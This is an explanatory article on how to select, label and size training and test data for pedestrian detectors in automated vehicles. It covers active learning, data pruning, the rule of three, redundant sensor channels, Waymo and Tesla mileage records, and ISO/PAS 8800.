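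An image's rarity can be calculated from a list of what it contains. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) gives each element *e* the score log((*N* + α)/(*n*ₑ + α)), where *N* is the number of images, *n*ₑ is the number that contain *e*, and α is a small constant. With 100,000 images and α = 1, "wheelchair" scores 6.9 if it appears in 100 images, and "night" scores 2.3 if it appears in 10,000. The method adds up the scores of the elements in an image and corrects for long lists, so that a crowded but ordinary street is not rated as rare.

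Severity concerns the harm if the detector misses the person. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, combine the distance *d* with the earliest time *t* at which a collision could happen:

κ = ⅔ · (1 − (*t*/*t*ₘₐₓ)²) + ⅓ · (1 − (*d*/*d*ₘₐₓ)²)

The wheelchair user scores 0.71 if the limits are 5 seconds and 50 metres and a collision is possible in 3 seconds. Someone at the same distance who cannot reach the car's path within 5 seconds scores 0.28.

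### Where uncertainty and diversity disagree

In this made-up example, a team has labelled two images, with brightness 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Brightness is the only feature, and the team can label only two more images.

| Image | Brightness | Confidence | Entropy | Distance to nearest labelled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: person half behind a van | 7.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B: the next frame of A | 7.1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
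| C: person in full view | 8.5 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| D: person in dark clothes at night | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 7.0 |
| E: person at dusk | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 4.0 |

Uncertainty sampling selects A and B, which are nearly identical, and leaves out the night image because the detector predicts with high confidence that nobody is there. Core-set selection takes D and then E, but leaves out the half-hidden person, the daytime example that would improve the detector most. Combining the two methods would select A and D. *Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) combines them by first narrowing the pool to a diverse set of images, then selecting the most uncertain images from that set.

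### When to keep the hard examples

Before 2022, researchers had found that they could discard the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues worked out when this succeeds, using a simple model in which a network must learn a flat boundary between two classes. Examples are harder the closer they are to the boundary.

Choosing which examples to label can reduce error faster than a power law, as when a classifier has to learn a single threshold between 0 and 1. With *n* random labelled examples, the gap between the nearest examples on either side of the threshold averages about 2/(*n* + 1). If the team can always label an example in the middle of the remaining gap, each label halves it. After 20 labels, the gap averages about 0.095 with random examples and is about one millionth with chosen ones.

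But the pool must contain an example in the right place each time. With 1,000 random examples in the pool, even the best selection leaves a gap of about 0.002. Sorscher and colleagues found the same limit in their model. If a team always keeps the hardest examples and they make up a fixed fraction of the pool, the error eventually follows the ordinary power law. The error continues to fall exponentially only if the team keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

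When data are scarce, keeping the hard examples makes the network worse. Consider a simple learning rule that sets the weights to the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each example pushes the weights in the right direction by an amount equal to its distance from the boundary, and pushes them randomly in all other directions. An easy example at distance 2 therefore gives 20 times as much useful push as a hard one at 0.1, with the same noise. Once the network's boundary is roughly right, easy examples add little, and hard ones show where it is still slightly wrong. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the better choice also switched from easy to hard examples as the dataset grew.

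The gain also depends on how accurate the difficulty scores are. If the network that computes the scores has a decision boundary 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, this limit rises to 46 percent.

On ImageNet, most pruning scores worked poorly, and the best ones let Sorscher and colleagues discard only about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. All the scores also worsened class imbalance, so the researchers had to restore some of the balance by hand. The same effect would be a risk in driving data, where the rare classes are often vulnerable road users. The researchers could discard far more data when fine-tuning pretrained networks, and one fine-tuned on a tenth of CIFAR-10 matched one fine-tuned on all of it.

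Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score generally fails when a team keeps 30 percent of the data or less, the range where the large gains should appear. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that the right cut-off for web data depends on how much compute the team will use for training.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to imperfect labels. They compared small and large datasets with good and poor labels. Using all the data was best in three of the four cases, and keeping only hard examples was best in the fourth, when data were plentiful and the labels good.

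In tests of language models on competition mathematics, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7 percent on average, compared with 50.2 percent for one trained on 114,000. But on the hardest questions, scores rose from 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 64.9 percent with a million. Mathematics is very different from street images, but a detector's dangerous cases are often its hard ones too, so a team should not prune its training data based on an average score.

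### Selection against random choice in driving data

The most useful recent comparison for camera detection is *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026). It simulated active learning on BDD100K, starting with labels for 5 percent of 67,363 images and adding 5 percent per round up to 25 percent.

Their own method estimates how likely each predicted box is to contain each type of error, and weights each type by how much correcting it would raise the mAP. It starts from a random selection and replaces an image only if a similar one clearly scores higher. The table shows the mAP in percent, averaged over the learning curve. The first two columns differ in their random seeds, and the third repeats the first with longer training.

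| Selection method | Seeds 1 | Seeds 2 | Seeds 1, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.3 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 12.8 | 12.3 | 17.2 |
| BADGE | 12.8 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Rarity of the detector's features | 12.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| Core-set, features from another network | 13.8 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Nakaya and colleagues | 13.9 | 13.2 | 18.9 |

On driving images, selecting by uncertainty did worse than random choice every time, and core-set selection did better. But on COCO's everyday photographs, core-set selection came last with both pairs of seeds, so its success may not carry over to other data.

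In a separate test on BDD100K, images selected by rarity had more detector errors than those selected by Nakaya and colleagues' method (about 86 per image compared with 83), but retraining on them gave an mAP 0.3 points lower. Finding images that the detector gets wrong is therefore not enough, because retraining may not correct the errors, or the errors may hardly affect mAP.

Their own method's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The method used 1,500 additional labelled images to estimate errors, nearly half as many as the team labels in one round. A version with the internal features shuffled between images also did slightly better on BDD100K, so it is unclear which part of the method helps. Nakaya and colleagues say their results do not establish that the method reduces the number of labels needed.

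Dimlioglu and colleagues did measure savings, but for planning rather than perception. Their method, MOSAIC, groups clips by city and adds a few from each group in trial runs. It then fits a curve for the gain from *n* clips, *a* · (1 − e^(−*n*/τ)), and takes each new clip from the city with the largest expected gain. Suppose one city can add up to 4 points (*a* = 4) with τ = 500, and another up to 8 points (*a* = 8) with τ = 4,000. The first clip adds about 0.008 points in the first city and 0.002 in the second, so the method starts with the first city and turns to the second after about 690 clips.

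| Clips needed to match random choice | 1,000 random clips from OpenScene | 400 random clips from Navtrain |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 8,000 | 800 |
| Core-set | 220 | 316 |
| MOSAIC | 180 | 152 |

Navtrain already consists of selected, difficult driving, which probably explains why selection saves less there. A percentage saving therefore reflects how repetitive the pool is as much as it reflects the selection method.

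In *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025) mirrored each laser scan and compared the number of detected boxes in the two versions. Selecting scans in which the numbers differed took half as many labels as random selection to reach the same mAP on KITTI. However, starting with the most inconsistent scans was worse than random selection when only 20 to 40 percent of the data was labeled, much as Sorscher and colleagues' theory would suggest. For cyclists, who made up under 5 percent of the labels, selection brought no gain until more than 40 percent of the scans were labeled. The curves show the best of three runs, which makes the savings look larger.

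In other results on KITTI, *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) matched training on the whole dataset by selecting 24 percent of the samples, while *TSceneJAL* (2024) needed 60 to 80 percent.

In segmentation, people can label small regions instead of whole images. *Exploring Spatial Diversity for Region-based Active Learning* (2025) reached 95 percent of the performance of full labelling with labels for only 5 to 9 percent of the pixels, by choosing regions that the network was uncertain about and that were spread across the image. The labelling work probably falls by less than the number of labelled pixels, because uncertain regions tend to lie along the edges of objects, where labelling is slow.

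A team with a new driving dataset would do better to start by choosing diverse examples than by choosing those the network is uncertain about, and should always label an equally large random sample for comparison.

### Adding rare scenarios on purpose

A simpler approach is to find the scenarios in which a network does badly and add more examples of them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They divided driving data into 23 scenario types, picked two on which their planner performed poorly, and increased the number of examples of those two while keeping the total at 2 million.

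| Scenario type | Examples | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change at a side road | 4,972 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.529 m |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.593 m |

The errors fell by 33 and 25 percent. (The paper gives 22.8 percent for the second, which does not match its other figures.) Zheng and colleagues conclude that targeted additions are more efficient than adding data indiscriminately, but they did not test random additions in this experiment.

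In their learning curve, error across all scenarios was proportional to the number of examples raised to the power of −0.188. At that rate, reductions of 25 and 33 percent would take about 4.5 and 8.3 times as much data, or 7 to 15 million additional examples, whereas the targeted approach used fewer than 17,000 for either type. The comparison is rough because the curve describes the average and may not hold for these two types, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result concerns planning, and a detector might gain less from additional examples that look much alike.

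### The fleet data loop

Companies with cars on the road repeat this process continuously. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call it a data flywheel. A typical round has five steps:

1. Trigger. Software flags a clip in which something seems to have gone wrong, for example because the camera and radar disagree or the driver braked unexpectedly.
2. Mining. Engineers search the recordings for similar clips, since one example is rarely enough. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo sorted its driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones and unusual objects, using hand-written rules and AI models that interpret images and text.
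3. Labelling. Software proposes labels, and people check or correct them.
4. Retraining. The team trains the network again on the old and new data.
5. Regression test. The team tests the new network on fixed sets of clips, including those from past failures, to make sure that nothing that worked before has become worse.

In an Nvidia experiment described in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020), engineers used recording details to shortlist 2 million night images, then used active learning to choose 19,000 of them, less than 1 percent, for labelling. They set aside a tenth of the newly labelled images for testing, which is good practice because the old test set may contain few examples of the problem the new images are meant to address.

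Automatic labels are weakest for rare classes, where they would help the loop most. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compared detectors trained on automatic and human labels from BDD100K. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the best average precision from automatic labels was 0.43 for pedestrians, compared with 0.51 from human labels. For riders, it was 0.04, compared with 0.31. More descriptive class names might help automatic labeling find some of the riders it missed, but for now people need to label the rare classes.

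Developers disclose the scale of their data loops more readily than the details. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the Critic, an AI system that looks for poor driving in the millions of miles Waymo's cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. These figures are not enough to determine how many clips the companies label, how often the labels are wrong, or how much each round improves pedestrian detection.

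### Synthetic images

If mining finds too few examples, a team can generate them. Some generators, called world models, produce driving video from a description or a layout of the scene. Generated examples need no manual labeling, as in SMIRK's simulator, and the team doesn't have to wait for a dangerous situation to occur.

The measured gains from synthetic images are smaller than early papers suggested. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, noticed that earlier studies usually trained on synthetic images before real ones, so their networks trained for twice as long as the comparison network. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training time on real nuScenes data alone, the network reached 38.4 percent mAP, compared with 35.4 to 38.1 percent for networks that also used images from earlier generators.

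The Dream4Drive method inserts three-dimensional models of objects into real video and uses a world model to make the result look natural. Adding 420 of these samples to 28,130 real ones raised the mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 percent. With twice the training time, the gain shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Synthetic data look more promising for filling a specific gap. *M4World* (2026) generated clips of a truck hauling trees, and training on them helped a detector find more such trucks while its ordinary score stayed about the same. Real images are still necessary, because generated ones can differ in texture, lighting and sensor noise. *RAFT* (2025) adapted a segmentation network from synthetic street scenes to real ones and got its best result by labelling 5 percent of the real data.

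### Blind spots, skewed frequencies and wrong labels

A model gives no uncertainty signal for something it has never learned to represent. The detector in the earlier example rated the dark road as almost certainly empty. Nakaya and colleagues point out that a missed object has no box and therefore no error score. The fleet loop has the same weakness if nothing else in the car detects the missed person.

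One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random clips. These help find moderately rare scenarios that were missed, but 1,000 random clips have only about a 10 percent chance of including a scenario that occurs once in 10,000 clips. To find scenarios that rare, a team needs other sensors, features from another network, or a list of conditions to search for.

Selecting examples also changes how often each kind appears in the training data. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) describes active learning as a form of intelligent oversampling, and a network trained on oversampled data learns the wrong base rates. Suppose wheelchair users make up one in ten pedestrians in the training data but one in 1,000 on the road. If a classifier that was well calibrated on the training data gives a 50 percent probability that a pedestrian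 uses a wheelchair, the true probability on the road is about 0.9 percent.

A team can correct this by weighting each example by its frequency in operation divided by its frequency in the dataset, or by recalibrating the outputs on random clips. Weighting fails for kinds of images that the selection method never picks, because the dataset has no examples of them to weight. This is another reason to keep a random reserve.

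Hard examples are often mislabelled, because a correct prediction looks like a large error when the label is wrong. If 2 percent of all labels are wrong and 90 percent of those errors fall in the hardest tenth of the data, 18 percent of that tenth is mislabelled. A team that keeps only the hardest tenth would then train on data with nine times the original rate of label errors.

The remedy is to audit the labels of the hardest examples before training on them. Software can help choose which labels to check. On Cityscapes, *A2LC* (2025) beat an earlier label-correction method with a fifth of the budget. Lyssenko and colleagues had to clean nuScenes similarly, because converting its three-dimensional boxes to two-dimensional ones had placed boxes for pedestrians seen by the side cameras in front-camera images. A loss that emphasises pedestrians in danger would have magnified these errors.

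Weights in the loss raise a different problem, because choosing them requires a judgement about safety. Lyssenko and colleagues weight the time to a possible collision twice as heavily as distance, and someone has to justify that ratio. *EPSM* instead uses a circular danger zone with a diameter of eight times the pedestrian's speed, and its severity score also accounts for age. The two methods can rank the same people differently.

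Weighting the loss by danger can add little weight to the pedestrians a detector almost completely misses. Lyssenko and colleagues start from the focal loss, −α(1 − *p*)² log *p*, which gives less weight to pedestrians the detector already finds easily, and change the exponent from 2 to 2 − κ. For a pedestrian in the greatest danger, κ is 1, which multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is 10 if the detector is already 90 percent confident but only 1.1 if it is 10 percent confident. Even so, two detectors trained this way on nuScenes missed fewer pedestrians in danger, with no loss of performance on the others.

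A hazard analysis lists what can go wrong and how serious the consequences would be, which lets others check the basis for these choices. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Exposure comes from the frequencies in the data, and severity can come from the hazard analysis, which should cover unnecessary braking as well as missed people. A team can then retrain with somewhat different weights. If the number of misses in any class changes a lot, the choice of weights needs a stronger justification.

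## Why proving safety takes different data from training

Training data only have to improve the network, which they can do even if hard cases are overrepresented and some labels are wrong. Test data used to prove safety must support an estimate of how often the network fails on the road. So their mix of conditions must match the mix in operation, or differ from it in a way the team can correct for, and their labels must be wrong less often than the network is.

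Training and proving safety also require different amounts of data. When Zheng and colleagues added about 1,900 training examples of cars joining a highway, their planner's error in that situation fell by a quarter. If a team tested a finished network on 1,900 new cases and saw no failures, it could conclude only that the network fails in fewer than about one case in 630.

### The rule of three

That conclusion comes from the rule of three, which uses the same calculation as Hauer and colleagues' rule for when to stop recording. If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each independent encounter, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, and a detector with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to have no misses.

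After *n* encounters without a miss, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 3/*n*. To show a miss rate below one in a million, it needs 3 million encounters without a miss. For 99.99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2.

If the detector does miss someone, the number grows:

| Misses in the test | Replaces the 3 | Encounters needed to show one in a million |
|---|---|---|
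| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 17.0 million |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for 3 million encounters and extends the test to 4.7 million after one miss, a detector that misses exactly one in a million passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. A detector that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One that misses half as often as allowed has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million encounters without a miss, and one that misses a tenth as often as allowed has a 74 percent chance.

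Because the encounters must be independent, a team has to count scenarios instead of frames. Even if the network missed nothing in SMIRK's verification set of 1,848 scenarios, that would show only that it misses fewer than about one in 600 scenarios, and only for the three pedestrian figures in that set.

### From German road deaths to labelled images

A German government ethics committee wrote that approving automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much labelled data it would take to prove directly that the perception system meets this standard.

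Gottschalk and colleagues started from the 3,046 people who died on German roads in 2019, a rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres (1.1 on motorways), or one per 250 million kilometres. The average driver causes a fatal accident less often than that, because some accidents kill several people and many victims did not cause the accident. They therefore used 250 million kilometres as the lower limit for the distance an average driver covers per fatal accident caused, and 2.5 billion as the upper limit. One car driving nonstop at 50 to 100 km/h would need 285 to 5,700 years to cover these distances.

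| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| One labelled frame every | 10 m | 1 m |
| Frames per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Times safer than a human driver | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the risk allowed for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames to label | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
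| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 |
| Total labelling cost | €1.16 trillion | €518,000 trillion |

The paper's text gives €51,800 trillion for the unfavourable case, a tenth of the figure in its table. For comparison, Germany's economic output in 2019 was about €3.5 trillion. The cost per frame is based on 5 to 90 minutes of work at €9.19 to €15 an hour.

The spacing of the frames depends on an assumption about how correlated they are. Gottschalk and colleagues reasoned that frames less than a metre apart are nearly the same, while safety at one point is little evidence of safety 10 metres further on. But at 50 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, and a pedestrian often stays in view for longer than that, so consecutive frames can show the same pedestrian. If one frame every 100 metres were enough, the labelling cost would fall by another factor of ten, though the car would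 still have to drive just as far.

They also kept frames without other road users, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have happened in situations that people consider harmless.

Several of the factors are guesses, which Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc, but the conclusion holds even after large corrections to them. If the system only has to match human drivers and perception may use up the whole allowed risk, the favourable case still requires 75 billion frames and costs €58 billion. The main way to reduce this is to measure something more common than deaths. Injuries are over a hundred times as frequent, so measuring them instead would lower the cost to roughly half a billion euros.

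Software could label the frames far more cheaply than people could. But if its labels are wrong once in 1,000 frames, they can't show that a network fails only once in a million frames.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock estimated only the driving distance needed for valid evidence that automated vehicles drive better than people. Gottschalk and colleagues summarise the estimate as hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres.

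### Two channels that miss the same person

Redundant perception channels would reduce these amounts if their misses were independent. Suppose a car has two channels and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. If each misses one person in 1,000, independently of the other, both miss the same person only once in a million. Showing a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,700 encounters per channel, rather than the 3,000 for a single channel, because the conclusion has to hold for both. The total is 7,400 encounters instead of 3 million. In the calculation for German roads, two independent channels reduce the favourable case from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and three reduce it to 1.5 million.

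If the misses have a correlation ρ, the chance that both channels miss is about

*p*² + ρ*p*

where *p* is the miss rate of each channel. Even a small ρ matters, because *p*² is so much smaller than *p*. For a joint miss rate of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Correlation of misses | Each channel may miss | Encounters needed for both channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 7,400 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 75,000 |
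| 0.25 | 1 in 250,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600,000 | 4.4 million |

When the correlation between channels is 0.6, testing them separately takes more data than testing the whole system directly. A team also has to prove that the correlation is low, and Gottschalk and colleagues showed that this takes about as much data as the direct test. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is around 2.7 million encounters.

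They then measured the correlation in small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and on CIFAR-10, and varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. They repeated each combination ten times.

When the networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks had the lowest uncertainty. This is a safety problem because a check based on uncertainty would also miss those shared errors.

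Next, they added a penalty to the loss when two networks made the same mistake. A strong penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from over 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty brought the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The effect is clearest with five networks. If five networks, each 92.45 percent accurate, made errors independently, all five would be wrong on about 2.5 images in a million. In the experiment, all five were wrong on about 4 percent of the letters, about 16,000 times as often.

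Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation between their errors was only about 0.24. All five were still wrong at once about 3 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this happen roughly 0.1 percent of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that correlations this low would reduce the required data by at most a factor of ten.

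Letters and rotated digits are very different from street scenes, and a camera and a laser scanner differ more than two views of a digit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real sensors fail together. They could clearly both fail in heavy fog, for example, or on wheelchair users if neither training set includes them. A team that relies on the two channels failing independently has to show that they do. Braking whenever either channel reports a pedestrian also means braking for the false alarms of both.

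### Where the driving record stands

Driverless fleets have now driven enough miles to provide direct evidence about injuries. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. For 7 events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 13.1, which is less than a seventh of 93, so Waymo's true rate of pedestrian-injury crashes is very probably below a seventh of the human rate.

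Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 750 million kilometres (466 million miles) without a death just to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in Germany, where there is one death per 250 million kilometres.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Companies report even scrapes that most drivers would never report to police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 such driverless crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the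 rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often, and that other vehicles ran into them 40 percent less often.

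The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars did not drive on freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The lack of freeway driving is the more serious limit. Empty seats probably explain little of the difference, because in Waymo's own data, crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did.

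### What a crash rate leaves open

This record is good evidence about Waymo's service on city streets, but it is weak evidence of how often a perception network misses a pedestrian. A miss may cause no crash because another sensor detects the person, the car is driving slowly, or the person steps back. Waymo's cars combine cameras, laser scanners, radar and maps, and a separate system checks each planned path.

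Suppose a car has one relevant encounter with a pedestrian per mile, and all 7 of Waymo's pedestrian crashes followed missed detections. The crash record is then consistent with a miss rate of 2.6 per million encounters if one miss in 100 leads to a crash, or 260 per million if only one in 10,000 does.

Failures can also happen after correct perception. A Waymo car might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In other cases, even the company's investigation does not separate the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars drove into freeway construction zones because of wrong priorities "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

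Updates cause a further problem, because the miles may have been driven with software that is no longer in use. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what others will do. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing. Miles driven before that release could not have revealed the fault. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo had to update 3,067 vehicles.

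Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. If one release drove 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its rate would be below 0.1 per million miles, about half the human rate. The same 30 million miles would provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. To count older miles, a company has to argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Regression tests can support this argument, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include.

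On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had again entered a construction closure after the recall (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo's low crash rates on city streets did not show how its cars would handle freeway construction closures.

### Tesla's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly "10 billion miles of training data", because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". As worded, this is a threshold for training. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the statement, and Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* identifies it as a reply on X to Paul Beisel, who had written about the gap between demonstrations and products.

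In its 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Tesla expected to need about 6 billion miles to prove safety well enough for worldwide regulatory approval. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) describes the change from 6 to 10 billion as a moved goalpost. If the 6 billion is the figure from the 2016 plan, this is a little unfair, because the two figures are for different things.

No derivation supports 10 billion miles as an amount of training data. A situation that occurs once in a billion miles would turn up about ten times, but the car would have to notice and save it, and nobody knows whether ten examples are enough. Tesla's cars had passed the threshold by May 2026. In October the company was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

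Ten billion miles would be plenty of data to prove safety. If they included no deaths, they would put the death rate at about a twentieth of Germany's. But a human driver supervised those miles, so the crash record measures the driver and the software together. It leaves out every software failure that the driver kept from becoming a crash.

Tesla has driven far fewer unsupervised miles. In July 2026 it announced 380,000 with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate is 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human crash rate in the IIHS study, and it is unclear what counts as notable. By December Tesla's robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure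 may include supervised driving.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Importance sampling means testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results, as with a balanced test set. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a half-hidden pedestrian at night, and the detector never misses anyone else. An overall miss rate of one in a million then corresponds to one in 1,000 among these hard encounters, so 3,000 of them can replace 3 million ordinary ones. This makes importance sampling an efficient way to measure known weaknesses, but it can't rule out unknown ones, because the saving depends on assuming that the detector never misses anyone else. Proving that the other 99.9 percent of encounters have a miss rate below one in a million again takes 3 million encounters.

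Simulation can produce any number of rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence years before the fleet has driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, but it includes only crashes that people had. Software may make other mistakes more often than people do, such as driving between the cones of a closed lane. A perception team also has to check that failures in simulation match those on the road, which is hardest for the rarest failures.

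A component-level target reduces the number of encounters needed to test the detector. If the rest of the car acts as a backup that prevents a collision after 999 of every 1,000 misses, the detector can be allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss are enough to show that it meets this target. The proof then depends on the 999-in-1,000 figure, which correlated errors can make wrong. Component targets are still the most practical choice for a perception team, provided the team tests the detector and the backup on the same difficult cases and counts how often both fail.

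Monitoring vehicles in operation finds failures that earlier tests missed. Waymo recorded the first known school-bus failure on 22 September 2025, identified the cause in October and began installing a correction on 5 November. A large fleet encounters rare events quickly, but other road users are exposed to any failures until they are corrected. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against relying on monitoring alone, since it means judging the risk only after the vehicles are on the road.

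A company can limit the exposure by starting with a few cars and adding more as the evidence grows. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new fleet needs to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than they are.

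## What standards and laws require of training data

No major standard or law for automated vehicles sets a minimum number of training images. Some set criteria for the data, and most prescribe a process for choosing, checking and documenting the data. The manufacturer has to work out the number and justify it.

| Document | Amount of training data | Criterion | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | None | None specific to data | Development and test methods, chosen by level of risk |
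| ISO 21448 | None | A limit on the remaining risk, which the manufacturer sets | Find hazardous scenarios and reduce them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | None | Properties such as completeness and independence | A dataset lifecycle with safety analysis |
| AMLAS, a method from the University of York | None | Relevance, completeness, accuracy, balance | A structured safety argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | None | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Data governance, including an assessment of the quantity needed |
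| United Nations Regulation 157 | None | Driving performance | Audits and vehicle tests |

### How ISO/PAS 8800 fits with the older standards

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip corrupting one of the detector's weights. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes because few of the training images showed one.

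The specification itself, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as engine-tuning software, which needs no information about surrounding traffic.

The older standards differ in their use of numerical limits. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. The rating determines which methods they should use, so the standard doesn't require a failure rate for software. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to set a numerical limit on the remaining risk. A team can use this limit to calculate how much test data it needs, for example with the rule of three, but not how much training data.

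ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out detailed requirements because, according to ISO, the uses of AI in vehicles vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for one set of requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own assurance argument instead, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. The specification also covers machine learning in general, without going into the details of deep neural networks, so it could hardly contain a formula for sizing a pedestrian detector's training set.

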